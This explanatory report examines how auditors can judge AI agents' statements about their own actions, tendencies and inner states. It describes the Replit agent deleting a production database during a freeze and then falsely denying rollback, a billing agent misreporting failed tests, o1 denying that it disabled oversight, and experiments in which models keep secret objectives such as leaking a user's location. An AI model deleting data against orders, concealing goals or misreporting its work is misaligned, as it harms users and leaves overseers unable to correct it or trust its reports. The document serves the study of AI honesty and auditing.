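In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for his company SaaStr with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software to a user's instructions. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database. It then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in posts quoted in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

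The successful rollback settled the question without any evidence about the model. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide also contradicted the agent by listing database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The successful rollback is better evidence, because a guide may be out of date or not apply to a particular failure. But this kind of test only works while the backup exists. SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery.

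The evidence fits a confabulation better than a lie, which is what Lemkin called the statement. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent didn't have access to the proper internal documents. SaaStr also lists the missing documentation among the causes. Masad had an interest in this explanation, since a missing document is less embarrassing for Replit than a deceptive agent. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated its response or not known about the recovery options. An auditor would need the agent's full input when it made the statement to decide between the two, but the published material is mainly screenshots and posts.

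The agent also made several admissions, not all of them true. It admitted deleting the database without permission, which the missing data supported. It also said it had destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback disproved this. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and no other evidence confirms or contradicts that claim. The widely repeated count of lost records, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, also appeared in the agent's admission. SaaStr repeated the figures after the recovery, when it could have counted the records, but didn't say whether it had.

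### An AI companion and its memory

Lemkin could test the agent's statement by pressing a button. Users cannot test a claim like "I have learned what interests you" so directly, because it depends on processes they never see. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited such claims by Lita, a companion agent they had built at a Japanese consulting company. Lita exchanged messages with nine of their colleagues for about a month, often starting the conversation itself.

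The audit uses the agent's description of itself, its users' judgments of that description, the logs of everything it wrote to memory, and its source code. The auditors split the description into separate claims and decide what evidence would establish each one and where to find it. They then compare each claim with the users' judgments, the logs and the code, and label it supported, contradicted or unresolved. "Unresolved" is broader than Zhao's "undecidable" because it also covers claims that nobody audited, so the auditors have to give a reason whenever they use it.

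Turning a description into claims can change it. Ikeda and Ishikawa had Claude Opus 4.6 condense Lita's notes about itself into a short self-portrait and seven statements, which they then revised. Lita's 33 notes about its own growth each recorded a small change. These became the single, broader claim that Lita feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone, and the users rated that claim.

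Lita had three long-term stores, one each for facts about each user, observations of each user's habits, and notes about itself. In the second and third, each new entry started with a confidence of 0.3. If a later entry matched it, the software was supposed to merge the two and raise the confidence by 0.1. To find matches, it split entries at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. But Lita wrote in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and could never find a match. In 586 writes to the two stores, no entry's confidence rose.

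The software was meant to discard the entries with the lowest confidence when a store was full. Since all entries had the same confidence, it discarded the oldest, and 296 of the 402 observations about users were gone by the end. The software kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative. Some loss was unavoidable because the store had room for only 12 observations per user, but if merging had worked, it would have combined repeated observations and left more room for others.

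The table compares five claims with the evidence. Each percentage is an average rating, rescaled so that 0% is the bottom of the original scale and 100% is the top.

| Claim | Users' rating | Logs and code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported as a habit of speech |
| Lita remembered earlier talks | 67% | All 253 stored facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | Supported |
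| Lita understood my interests | 50% | Most observations discarded, none ever reinforced | Planned accumulation contradicted, understanding by other means unresolved |
| Lita was changed by its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | Notes about itself never merged | Planned accumulation contradicted, change by other means unresolved |
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 81% | Not audited | Unresolved |

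The third row is the most useful for judging self-reports. Users gave a middling rating to an ability whose main mechanism had never worked. They could notice when Lita remembered or forgot something, but not the hundreds of observations it had dropped. They could use a command to list what Lita currently remembered about them, but not what it had lost. An auditor who read only the conversations would have missed the loss too. But the logs don't refute the claim, because Lita still used the 106 observations it had kept and may have understood some users partly through those.

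Ikeda and Ishikawa also asked how many notes about itself Lita would have accumulated if its test for matching notes had worked. They had GPT-4o judge which of the 184 notes matched. It found one merge when both notes had to record the same realization, and 47 when the later note only had to add nothing new about Lita. Two people who applied the looser rule to 100 pairs agreed on 58, hardly more than chance, so the figure of 47 depends on a judgment that people don't make consistently. A repaired Lita would also have written different notes, because the software fed some of its stored notes into later prompts.

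The ratings are weak evidence. They came from nine colleagues of the developers, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, nobody can compare a user's rating with that user's logs. The developers also audited their own system, but their finding about the merges is much stronger because it follows from the code and is consistent with every log entry. It also doesn't depend on whether Lita's claims were lies or confabulations. Lita couldn't see whether its notes had merged, and Ikeda and Ishikawa had designed it to describe its own growth.

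### Confessions

Some developers try to make self-reports more reliable through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, called a confession, after its answer when a system message requests one. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

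During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore earns a reward for the admission without losing any reward for the answer. Under ordinary training, an admission might lower the answer's score, so the model could learn to hide the cheating.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, a false self-report that anyone could refute by counting. In its confession, the model acknowledged that it had annotated the sentences with word counts but had not met the requirement.

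OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool, and used that grader to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is easier to write than a convincing false one. The grader often has no independent record of what the model did, so if a false account were just as easy to write, the training could reward plausible confabulations.

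The main published result is that "false negatives" had an average probability of 4.4% in tests designed to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI defines these as cases where the model didn't comply and then didn't confess. Read literally, this is a share of all runs, and an auditor needs the share of violations that the model failed to admit:

P(no confession | violation) = P(violation and no confession) / P(violation)

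The model failed to admit 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half the runs, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. The announcement also gives no rate of false confessions, so an auditor can't calculate how much more strongly to suspect a violation after a confession.

According to OpenAI, most missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A clean confession is therefore weakest as evidence about errors the model didn't recognize. If the billing agent never saw the failed test, honesty training wouldn't help it report the failure. Nobody can request a confession from a model that is no longer available, so for an auditor who has only records, the company would have to request and store one after every job.

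### Training a model to admit factual errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit larger secrets. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. In half, the model gave a correct answer and then confirmed it, and in the other half it gave a wrong answer and then admitted the error. None of the conversations involved secret goals. The researchers call this self-report fine-tuning.

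The researchers then gave the model four long tasks unrelated to school questions. In one, it planned a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for conference visitors but chose only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The secret objective was in the system prompt, along with an order to keep it confidential. For each task, the researchers produced 20 transcripts with a hidden objective and 20 control transcripts without one. They asked the model ten times per transcript whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user, and it had to choose between a statement that it did and a statement that it did not.

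The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective. The trained model had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false admissions, of 0.98 out of 1. It falsely admitted a hidden objective in 0% to 1% of the control cases. In a longer interrogation, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. It was still as capable of carrying out its hidden objectives as before.

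The model admitted what the prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Depending on the task, it achieved the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs. An admission that it was supposed to share the user's location is therefore not evidence that it did so. An auditor would have to establish that from the mail server's log. An auditor with a complete record could also read the hidden objective in the system prompt, so the method would be most useful for objectives that aren't written down.

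Li and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on how the model was trained. When they trained it only to admit wrong answers that someone else had put into the conversation, without training it to produce them itself, it revealed no details on any task and detected far fewer hidden objectives on two tasks. They also used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its answers to these false, which they were, removed most of the effect, while training it to call them true restored much of it. The model seems to carry over a habit of reporting what it believes is true, which may be wrong.

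Anthropic compared ways of making models honest, testing each on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

### What an admission or a denial adds

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent had a hidden objective, and the agent is the model that Li and colleagues trained. With equal numbers of hidden and control transcripts, the F1 score depends on the share t of hidden objectives that the model admits and the share f of control cases in which it makes a false admission:

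F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

An F1 of 0.98 and a false-admission rate of 1% imply that the model admits about 97% of the cases it should and misses about 3%. These figures are approximate because the published score is an average over four tasks.

The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 97% to 1%, or 97, which makes the odds 97 to 19 and raises the probability to about 84%. A denial has a ratio of 3% to 99%, or about 0.03, which lowers the probability to about 0.16%, roughly 1 in 630.

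The 84% depends heavily on the rate of false admissions, which the experiment measured on only 80 control transcripts. Asking about each one ten times adds less information than using more transcripts. Even if none of the 80 had produced a false admission, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. At that rate, an admission would raise the suspicion only to 58%. The table also includes a model that is better at keeping secrets and is assumed to admit only 30% of its hidden objectives.

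| Hidden objectives admitted | False admissions | Suspicion after an admission | Suspicion after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 84% | 0.16% |
| 97% | 3.7% | 58% | 0.16% |
| 30% (assumed) | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |

In the last row, the admission is still strong evidence, but the denial is almost no evidence. For the original GPT-4.1, which denied every hidden objective, a denial wouldn't lower the 5% at all. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Meinke and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1, when questioned, mostly denied having taken actions such as disabling oversight. Like an innocent-looking reasoning trace, a denial is reassuring only if tests have shown that the model admits such things when they are true.

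### Why the rates may not carry over

These rates describe one trained version of GPT-4.1. A small change in the training examples removed most of the effect, so an auditor can't assume that a later version trained with the same method, or the same version after more training, would admit as much. The rates also depend on the question. The model admitted less when Li and colleagues asked whether its behavior could cause harm, partly because overpriced flights are not obviously harmful. It also denied more when they asked open questions without asking a multiple-choice question first.

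The researchers also tried a setup closer to what an auditor of stored transcripts could use. They left the agent unchanged and had the trained version answer questions about the agent's transcripts as if it had written them. This setup was somewhat worse at detecting hidden objectives and much worse at revealing their content. It was also vulnerable to decoys, innocent secondary objectives included in the prompt as a cover story for the model. It still clearly outperformed questioning the original model, but it requires a model that the auditor can train.

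A model with a strong reason to conceal something is the most difficult case. In these experiments, the model's only reason was an instruction in the prompt, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a weak reason. Their training also made the model less obedient to system prompts in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Some of the admissions may therefore have come from disobeying the instruction to conceal, which wouldn't help with a model that got its objective from training rather than from a prompt. Such a model might also be unable to put its objective into words, and so might deny having it even when answering honestly.

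Pressing a model harder can also produce false details. Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training and forced its replies to begin with words such as "My secret objective is". This revealed every detail of the hidden objectives when the prompt contained no decoy cover story. When one was added, Claude gave the cover story in 97% to 100% of interrogations, often with invented details, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. The method makes a model complete a confession whether or not it has a hidden objective, so an auditor would need to try it on control cases before treating the result as evidence.

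An auditor can still use an admission to decide where to look. If the day-trip agent names the address that received the user's location, the auditor can search the mail server for messages to that address. Finding them would confirm the action without relying on the model's honesty. If the auditor finds none and the server's log is complete, the agent either never sent the location that way or gave the wrong address.

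## What a model says about its tendencies and inner states

If an agent admits sending an email, an auditor can search the mail server for it, but the auditor can't confirm statements about tendencies or inner states this way. An agent's statement that it "would never hide a failed test" describes a tendency, which shows only over many runs. A statement that it "notices something like curiosity" describes an inner state, which may leave no trace in any log. Both kinds of statement can appear in stored interviews, such as those Anthropic has committed to conducting with its models when it deprecates them.

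Suppose the company with the billing agent interviewed it before the developer withdrew the model. According to its answers, the agent always reports failed tests, and deadlines make no difference to it. The auditor has to decide whether these answers carry any information about this particular model.

### Introspection and its rivals

They would if they came from introspection, which is knowledge of its own states that a model has and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate it:

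1. The report is accurate.
2. It is grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The state influences the report inside the network. A model that infers its state by rereading its own earlier output doesn't meet this condition.
4. The model represents the state as its own before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model until "love" is the likeliest next word, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because it had to finish the sentence.

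A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned that phrase in training.

A model's self-reports have at least three possible sources other than its actual tendencies and inner states. The training text includes many human descriptions of inner life and of how AI assistants behave. Developers then train the model to play a certain character, which may be helpful and careful or may deny having feelings. The question itself can also suggest an answer. Any of these could lead a model to say "I always report failed tests", whether or not it does.

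### Predicting its own answers

A model that can introspect should predict its own behavior better than another model that has studied the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2025) tested this by asking, for example, what the second character of a model's response to a given prompt would be. They collected a model's answers and trained it on 30,000 examples to predict properties of those answers. They then trained a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers, using the same number and mix of examples. They tested both models on new kinds of prompts without letting them write out their reasoning.

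In every pairing, the model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The researchers also trained a self-predicting model to behave differently, without giving it any new facts about its behavior. Its predictions changed with its behavior, so it wasn't just reciting a memorized description.

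The model may internally compute the answer it would give and then read the property off that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that this simulation differs from examining one's own internal states, and that the training may have created the ability. The second objection matters more to an auditor, because a stored interview normally comes from a model without this training. Before the training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. Afterwards it was right 49.4% of the time. Even the trained models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and a billing repair is also a long output.

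### Acting on confidence

A model might have a usable internal signal but describe it badly. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore avoided self-reports and adapted tests that psychologists use with animals. In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's score. A model that can partly predict which questions it would get right should keep those questions.

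Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, after removing the effect of visible clues to difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. The highest remaining correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. The earlier test is an imperfect measure of what a model can answer during the game, since models changed nearly 30% of their answers on the questions they kept. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman could instead use their uncertainty in the earlier test, and the correlation reached almost 0.5.

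Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question again, is told that its previous answer was wrong (which may be untrue), and has to give a different one without seeing the first. Ackerman compared how often the model changed its answer with a control in which it was told only that the answer had been lost in transmission.

Some recent models changed their answers more often than in the control, but a model could also do this by answering more randomly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, found that the answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 became more random. The answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became less random, so anticipation is a better explanation for their changes.

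If the billing agent wrote "I'm not sure this fix works", that statement may therefore have been based partly on an internal signal. Ackerman scored only the models' choices in the games, so the results can't show how well a model's words match the signal.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested self-reports directly by planting a state in a model and asking about it. He recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those on a control prompt. The difference is a list of numbers that represents "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the numbers to them in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

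At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a later study that builds on the method, notes that the production models Lindsey tested made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. By the rule of three, the true rate of false reports could be as high as about 3%.

As with confessions about actions, a model's denial that an injection occurred is much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking an injection is as likely as not, and the model detects 20% of injections and falsely reports one in 3% of cases without one. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 and raises the probability of an injection to about 87%. A "no" lowers it only to about 45%, because the model misses most injections.

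Lindsey also tested what a model says about its intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its statement therefore depended on its earlier internal state but was wrong about who had chosen the word, so a report grounded in internal states can still mislead an auditor.

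Even a successful trial verifies only that the concept was present and which concept it was. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented other details, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense". The setting is also unnatural, and he draws no conclusion about subjective experience.

### What detection might consist of

Singh and colleagues suspected that models detect only that something is odd, not that the oddity is internal. They added a condition in which they left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only between an injection and no injection, it also labeled these prompts as injections. Given a third option for altered text, it did little better than chance, and Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models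 because outsiders have no access to their activations.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. In one, the label described how strongly the model's internal activity favored a memorized fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just two words from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before any processing. The classifier chose the right one of three labels 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models had scored 46% and 48%. Because a classifier that sees only the input can do at least as well, the models' success is no evidence of introspection.

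These results don't prove that models can't introspect. Singh and colleagues argue that behavioral tests could never settle the question, because everything a model writes, even a verdict on whether a film review is positive, depends on its activations. They want internal evidence that a separate process in the network monitors the others.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies components in Gemma 3 27B that respond to injected concepts and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model deny an injection. Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the network. The simplest rival explanation is that some injections merely push the model toward saying "yes". If a single direction in the activations did this, reversing an injection should stop it from working. But for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection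 both when the researchers added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it. Singh and colleagues reply that the same circuit could still be an ordinary anomaly detector.

Other researchers want to distinguish reports based on real access to an internal state from reports that merely correlate with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that models trained on correct reports learned to rely on signals that only accompany the state. Training them on artificially altered states made their reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a report and the behavior it describes share a cause in the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) intervenes on internal components to see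 whether this changes the report.

All these methods require the weights, so an auditor can't apply them to a stored interview. A developer could apply them before withdrawing a model and store the results with the interview. An auditor who has the complete input can at least check it for odd instructions that might explain why the model reported something unusual.

### Examples in the question

A model's self-report may also follow the material in the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, tested this with three small open models. The researchers shifted each model's activations toward joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers. They then asked the unaltered model what it would answer under one of these shifts, such as joy. Some prompts included four example answers from a different shift, such as anger.

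Each report's score was the number of words it shared with the anger answers minus the number it shared with the joy answers. A positive score means the report was closer to anger, the wrong emotion.

| Text compared | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, no examples in the prompt | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Report, with examples from the wrong emotion | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.114 |
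| Actual answer under the named emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The examples pulled all three models toward the wrong emotion. This effect largely disappeared when the prompt made the model correctly identify which emotion the examples came from. The first row is at least as strong evidence against the reports, because even without misleading examples they were barely closer to the actual answers than to the wrong ones.

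The unaltered model had no altered state to inspect, so this experiment tests prediction more than introspection. But interviewers often ask this kind of hypothetical question, such as "what would you do under a deadline?" An auditor should check whether the interviewer had already given example answers.

### Stated and observed tendencies

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. An auditor can compare the two by checking whether a model accurately predicts the situations in which it is likely to misbehave, and whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others act more cautiously.

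In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied the first question with twelve model configurations and nine tests of behavior, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each academic subject. The model had to predict these rates, and its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

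| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Self-reports based on a description were almost worthless for predicting the model's behavior. The model did better when it saw the questions, but no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. The other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better than its own answers did. These results are consistent with the model relying on a general picture of AI assistants learned from training text, and they give no sign that it has private knowledge of itself.

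Asking about the model itself changed the answers in one respect. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that worked from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore flattering to the model as well as uninformative.

On some of the tests with tools, most of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model, so each model had tendencies of its own to report. The result is less certain for the most advanced models. Several of them behaved so uniformly on the tests with tools that there was no variation to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar couldn't rule out that these models had recognized the tests. They also cite work in which stated preferences did predict behavior in particular settings, so an auditor may find exceptions.

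In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared 25 models with one another. Earlier studies had given models human personality tests, which might measure the wrong traits. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about typical behavior of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits.

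Models' self-descriptions correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The raters' scores were most reliable for how guarded a model is, yet self-descriptions correlated with those scores at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but its confidence interval included zero.

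Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. An auditor who checks self-reports only against another model's judgment could therefore overestimate their accuracy.

In a third comparison, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at single models and found that for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower behavioral scores.

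These failures are compatible with the success Binder and colleagues reported. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one short answer is present in the computation that produces the answer, so training can connect a report to that property. A claim like "I always report failed tests" is about a rate across many situations, which isn't present in any single computation.

### Welfare interviews

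Statements about inner states are even harder to test, because researchers have no agreed measure of a model's experiences to compare them with. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests, includes an independent welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research, based mainly on interviews. According to a summary of the card, *Eleos AI Research*, the model readily spoke as if it had experiences, but usually qualified this with phrases such as "something that functions like" a sensation. It also said it was uncertain whether it was sentient.

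The model's stated task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted what it did. Its behavior deviated from them in reliable patterns. According to its self-reports, it would do certain tasks if instructed but wouldn't choose them freely. Its answers repeatedly included requests for lasting memory, more self-knowledge and less of a tendency to hedge. They also included requests for a way to leave some conversations and for Anthropic to preserve its weights after deprecation.

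None of this establishes whether the model has experiences. A model might talk about curiosity whether it has experiences or has only learned how people and AI characters talk about it. The hedging is equally ambiguous, since developers can train a model to express uncertainty about its nature. Concept injection shows at most that a report depends on an internal state, not that the model experiences anything when it is in that state.

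The interviews are still worth collecting, partly because they can't be conducted once a model is gone. Interviewers can test a model's stated preferences against its choices, as Eleos did. They can also measure how easily leading questions change the answers, even without knowing which answers are true. Eleos found Mythos Preview much less suggestible on welfare topics than Claude Opus 4. A company can act on some requests without settling whether the model is sentient, and Anthropic already preserves the weights of its released models.

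### Validation on another version

If researchers have validated a question on one version of a model, an auditor might want to rely on another version's answer to it in a stored interview. The auditor could argue that both versions come from the same developer and share most of their training, so their reports should be about equally trustworthy. An experiment by Binder and colleagues gives this some support, because a model's self-predictions stayed accurate after further training changed its behavior.

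*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides evidence against this, having found large differences between versions of Gemma 3 27B that share the same initial training. The base version was not trained as an assistant. In the third version, the researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with refusals because they suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. The last two columns show how the likelihood ratio would change the estimate of an auditor who starts at 50%.

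| Version | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% | near 100% | 47% |
| Assistant, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

A "yes" from the assistant is strong evidence, but the same answer from the base version is worthless. An auditor who validated the question on the third version would give far too much weight to a "no" from the second version.

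A single stage of training can determine whether a model's reports of injections are informative. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published a copy from each stage. After the model had learned to imitate sample answers, it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After the next stage, which trained it to favor the better of two answers, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, with almost no false reports. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models did worse than variants built on the same base model but trained not to refuse.

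Training can change a model's tendencies as well as what it reports about them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior, and the models became better at predicting the behavior covered by those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their answers partly described their behavior before training. A later version of a model may likewise repeat a description that was accurate for its predecessor.

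Auditors need more than the fact that two versions of a model are related before they apply one version's validation to the other. If several versions with different later training had shown similar rates on the same question, an auditor could reasonably use the range of those rates for a version that is no longer available. A single validated version does not show how much the rates vary. It would be better for the developer to run the controlled tests on each version before withdrawing it, using the same wording as the interview.

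### Checks on a stored interview

The billing agent's auditor has a transcript of one interview but no access to the model. The auditor can still make several checks, starting with whether the system prompt or the interviewer's messages contain the answer, examples of it, or instructions about the model's character.

If the interviewer asked about the same tendency in several ways, the auditor can compare the answers, and contradictions count against the model's report. Contreras found that the 25 models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. An interview in only one format could hide such a conflict.

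Agreement between the answers is much weaker evidence that they are true, because a trained character can give the same false answer to every version of a question. Each trait in Contreras's questionnaire had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. This measures how well the answers to related questions agree, with a maximum of 1. Those values are excellent, but the questionnaire's results barely tracked behavior.

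Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent reliably reports failures. If 95% of reliable agents and 90% of unreliable ones would say that they always report failures, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and raises the probability to only 81%.

The auditor can also look up how other models answered the same question. If most of them also said they always report failed tests, the answer probably reflects how AI assistants describe themselves.

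Recorded behavior is the best check on what a model says about itself. In the 400 logged jobs, some of which lost their deadline through a fault, the agent misreported its test results 15 times, which contradicts the claim that it always reports failures. Most of the false reports came from jobs with a deadline. If the fault affected jobs at random, this is also evidence against the claim that deadlines make no difference.

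If the 400 jobs had contained no false reports, the rule of three would have put the rate of false reports in similar jobs below about 0.75%. The evidence would have come from the logs, and the interview would have added almost nothing. A clean record on those jobs would not have made the agent's other answers credible, such as its answer about whether it would resist a shutdown.

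## From evidence to verdict: rules in auditing, courts and AI law

The billing agent's auditor has to weigh several self-interested statements, including the agent's closing line, its interview, and any claims the company and the developer have made about it. Financial auditors and courts have long had rules for weighing such statements from people and companies, and much of the reasoning also applies to AI systems.

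### A company's own word in a financial audit

Financial auditors rank evidence by its source. Under PCAOB's AS 1105 and its international counterpart, ISA 500, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that someone passes on. Internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over how it produces them. A bank's letter to the auditor is therefore better evidence of a balance than the company's ledger. Likewise, if the provider sends copies of the model calls directly to the auditor, those copies are better evidence than the harness's log of the billing job.

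For financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, AS 1105 also covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to the auditor. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and test whether the company changed it or had controls against changes. If the billing company forwards the provider's copies, the auditor would need to do a similar check before treating them as outside evidence.

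The ranking has exceptions because an outside source may be badly informed or have an interest in the result. For example, a model's provider is outside the billing company but has an obvious interest if the question is whether its model lied.

Auditors also question a company's staff, which they call inquiry. Under AS 1105, inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. ISA 500 adds that answers may reveal an error but ordinarily can't establish by themselves that there is none. An employee may report no errors because there were none, or because they made one and are hiding it or never noticed it. An agent's denial of a hidden objective is inconclusive for the same reason.

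At the end of an audit, management signs a letter confirming, among other things, that it has given the auditor all relevant information. Under ISA 580, if management refuses to confirm this, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. Such written representations are necessary evidence, but they are never sufficient by themselves for any matter they cover, and receiving them doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor needs. OpenAI's attestation that it hadn't redacted the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack resembles such a letter. It put the company on record but couldn't replace an independent copy of the transcripts.

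An AI agent's confession or interview deserves less weight than a management representation letter. Managers who sign a false letter risk their jobs and may face prosecution, which gives them a reason to be careful. An agent faces no comparable penalty, so the auditor has to rely on tests of how often its statements are true.

### Machine output in US courts

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. US courts normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so machine-generated output usually isn't hearsay.

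In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth image, showing where border agents had arrested a man, wasn't hearsay. The court reasoned that no person had asserted the location, because the program had placed the marker automatically from GPS coordinates. A marker that someone had placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

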